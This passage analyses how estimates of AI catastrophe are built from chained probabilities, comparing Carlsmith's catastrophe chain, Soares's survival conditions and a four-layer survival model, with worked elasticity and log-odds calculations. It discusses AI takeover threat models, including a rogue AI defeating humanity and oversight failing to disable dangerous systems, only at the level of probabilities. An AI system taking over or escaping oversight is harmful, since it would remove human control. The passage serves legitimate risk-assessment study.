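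Carlsmith's appendix also rephrased his steps as claims about things going well, to help readers who feel that giving any claim a low probability is more rigorous. Soares replied that this did not change the argument's structure, because any one of the good outcomes was still enough for survival. He offered a different kind of argument, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%), and the research culture works on the problem seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not his own estimates, but he wanted Carlsmith to reconcile a chain for catastrophe with a chain for survival.

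Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that all three conditions were necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 20% chance otherwise, the probability of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to 62%.

He also argued that some events do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying is appropriate in such cases, and the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. The multiple-stage fallacy also involves neglecting other routes to the same outcome. He could think of some, such as people deploying dangerous systems without strong incentives or mishandling an easy alignment problem, but he doubted that they came close to half of the total.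 Soares agreed that some arguments are chains and some are not, but still thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, was the outcome that needed many conditions.

Eli Lifland, another reviewer, compared the problem to a strategy board game in which players try to reach a position from which they can expect to win. Here, that position is a world with safe AI systems in place and almost no chance that anyone will build a dangerous one. He accepted that Carlsmith's steps were technically sound, but thought they led readers to picture one particular system taking over, when safety requires that no developer deploys such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 64%. A reader who pictured only one developer might estimate a lower probability.

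Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and other dangers outside the report's scope. He conceded that the report could have put more weight on reaching a state in which nobody deploys dangerous systems. Lifland answered that this question still matters even to someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes, because it concerns which situations would be stable.

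Soares (2022), *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, goes further and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He lists three groups of conditions for survival. The state of the world must allow someone to use AI safely, researchers must solve the technical problem, and the first organisation to build AGI must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one and keep its technology from leaking.

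He raises the objection that this list could commit the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. The conditions are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably meet others, and he admits that the chance of survival is higher than the product. That chance also can't be lower than the chance that he is wrong about human competence, or that people avoid the problem, perhaps by copying human brains into computers first. A survival chain therefore has floors too. Two people whose conditions multiply to 1% and 0.01% differ by a factor of 100, but if both add a separate 5% chance of survival, they differ by a factor of only about 1.2.

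One commenter on Soares's 2022 post noticed that the list leaves out the assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If it might lose, people could survive without meeting the conditions on the list. Whether the AI would win is also the question behind Carlsmith's fifth step, which contributed most to his gap with the superforecasters. A survival chain can leave this assumption unstated, as a catastrophe chain can with a value judgement.

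### Elasticity in a survival chain

Let S be the probability of survival, so that P = 1 − S. If survival needs n conditions and each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, then

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Every condition has an elasticity of 1 for S, by the same proof as before. For P the result is different:

∂ln P / ∂ln sᵢ = −S / P

The resulting change in P is also the same for every condition, but its size depends on P. In Soares's example, S is 22.5% and P is 77.5%, so raising any condition by 1% lowers P by 0.29%. If P were 99%, the same increase would lower it by only 0.01%.

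The equality disappears if people think in terms of each condition failing. Write fᵢ for 1 − sᵢ. The elasticity of P with respect to fᵢ is

(fᵢ / sᵢ) × (S / P)

For the three conditions in the example, this is 0.29 for having enough time, 0.10 for an easy technical problem and 0.19 for a competent research culture. The most likely failure now has the largest effect, whereas the steps of a catastrophe chain all have equal effects on this measure.

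The choice between P and S also decides which disagreements look large:

| Two estimates of catastrophe | Ratio in P | Ratio in S | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 10 | 1.01 | 0.9 | 2.31 |
| 1% and 10% | 10 | 1.10 | 9 | 2.40 |
| 40% and 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20 | 0.81 |
| 90% and 99% | 1.10 | 10 | 9 | 2.40 |

Two pessimists who put P at 90% and 99% can't differ by more than a factor of 1.11 on any step towards catastrophe, because each step must have a probability of at least 90%. But the first thinks survival is ten times as likely as the second does. To find out why, they would have to list what survival requires and compare their probabilities for each requirement. For optimists, the catastrophe chain is more informative. When Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to above 10% in May 2022, he roughly doubled P but lowered his probability of survival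 by only about a twentieth.

### Survival stories as layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also begin with survival, but their structure is the opposite of Soares's. They describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or people could ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

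Any one of these layers is enough for survival, so catastrophe requires all four to fail, and its probability is the product of four conditional failure probabilities. The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head saves everyone. The table below shows their figures for five imaginary people. Each entry is the chance that a layer works if the previous ones have failed, and the last column is a new calculation.

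| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 34.4% |

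These are examples rather than forecasts, and they cover a few thousand years, so they aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070. Cappelen and colleagues do conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the total risk at or below 5%.

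They write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is actually the ratio of the two probabilities of destruction, 65.61% and 0.01%. The ratio for survival is only 2.9. (They also give a range of 24% to 81% for someone who puts each layer between 5% and 25%. The lower end should be 0.75⁴, or 32%.)

The steps of this chain are failures, so a log share has to compare the chances of failure. The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan differ by a factor of 2.2 in P. The alignment layer accounts for 59% of that gap and the oversight layer for 51%, while their disagreement about a ban offsets 17% of it, because the cultural plateau fan is more worried overall but has more faith in a ban. Two people who are both nearly sure a safeguard will work can still differ greatly in P, because raising confidence in it from 90% to 99% cuts its chance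 of failure from 10% to 1% and divides P by ten.

A published reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, says the approach reverses the usual starting point by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could save it. Cappelen and colleagues hoped this would make sceptics explain how humanity survives. But the structure still favours low risk estimates, since adding a fifth way to survive, also with a 50% chance, would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 3.1%.

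If survival instead required four conditions, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of catastrophe would be 93.75%. Two people could therefore assign 50% to all four steps and still differ by a factor of 15 on the probability of catastrophe, because one thinks a single success is enough for survival and the other thinks all four are necessary. Soares's view lies somewhere between the two, since he accepts that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. Asking which failures another success could make up for would reveal more about such a disagreement than comparing the figures for each step.

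### Log-odds as a scale for the whole estimate

Log-odds treat catastrophe and survival alike. For the whole estimate,

log-odds of P = ln P − ln S

Swapping P and S changes only the sign of the log-odds, so 1% and 10% are as far apart in the earlier table as 90% and 99%. Moving a person from the lower to the higher figure in either pair would take evidence that favoured catastrophe by 11 to one.

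However, the log-odds of the steps don't add up to the log-odds of the total. Two steps at 50% each have log-odds of zero, which would add up to zero, or 50%, when their product is 25%. As Howes shows, the log-odds of a product are

Σ ln pᵢ − ln(1 − P)

The second term depends on the product of all the steps. It is close to zero when P is small, so the log-odds are almost equal to the sum of the logarithms of the steps. Between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, the gap is 3.20 in ln P and 3.25 in log-odds, so changing scales would barely alter the log shares. Between Carlsmith and Kokotajlo, whose steps multiply to 44%, the gaps are 2.14 and 2.66. About a fifth of that log-odds gap can't be assigned to any single step without an extra rule.

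Equal small proportional changes in any two steps of a catastrophe chain still have equal effects on the log-odds. Each moves the log-odds by 1 / (1 − P) times the proportional change, a multiplier of 1.05 for Carlsmith and 1.77 for Kokotajlo. The multiplier changes with P, so the effects of large changes depend on their order, just as they do in percentage points.

Log-odds are also a poor guide to how much a reduction in risk is worth. Howes compares halving a risk of 50% with halving a risk of 1%. The first reduction is larger both in percentage points (25 against 0.5) and in log-odds (1.10 against 0.70). But if the figures are constant yearly risks of extinction, halving the 50% risk adds 2 years to humanity's expected survival, while halving the 1% risk adds 100.
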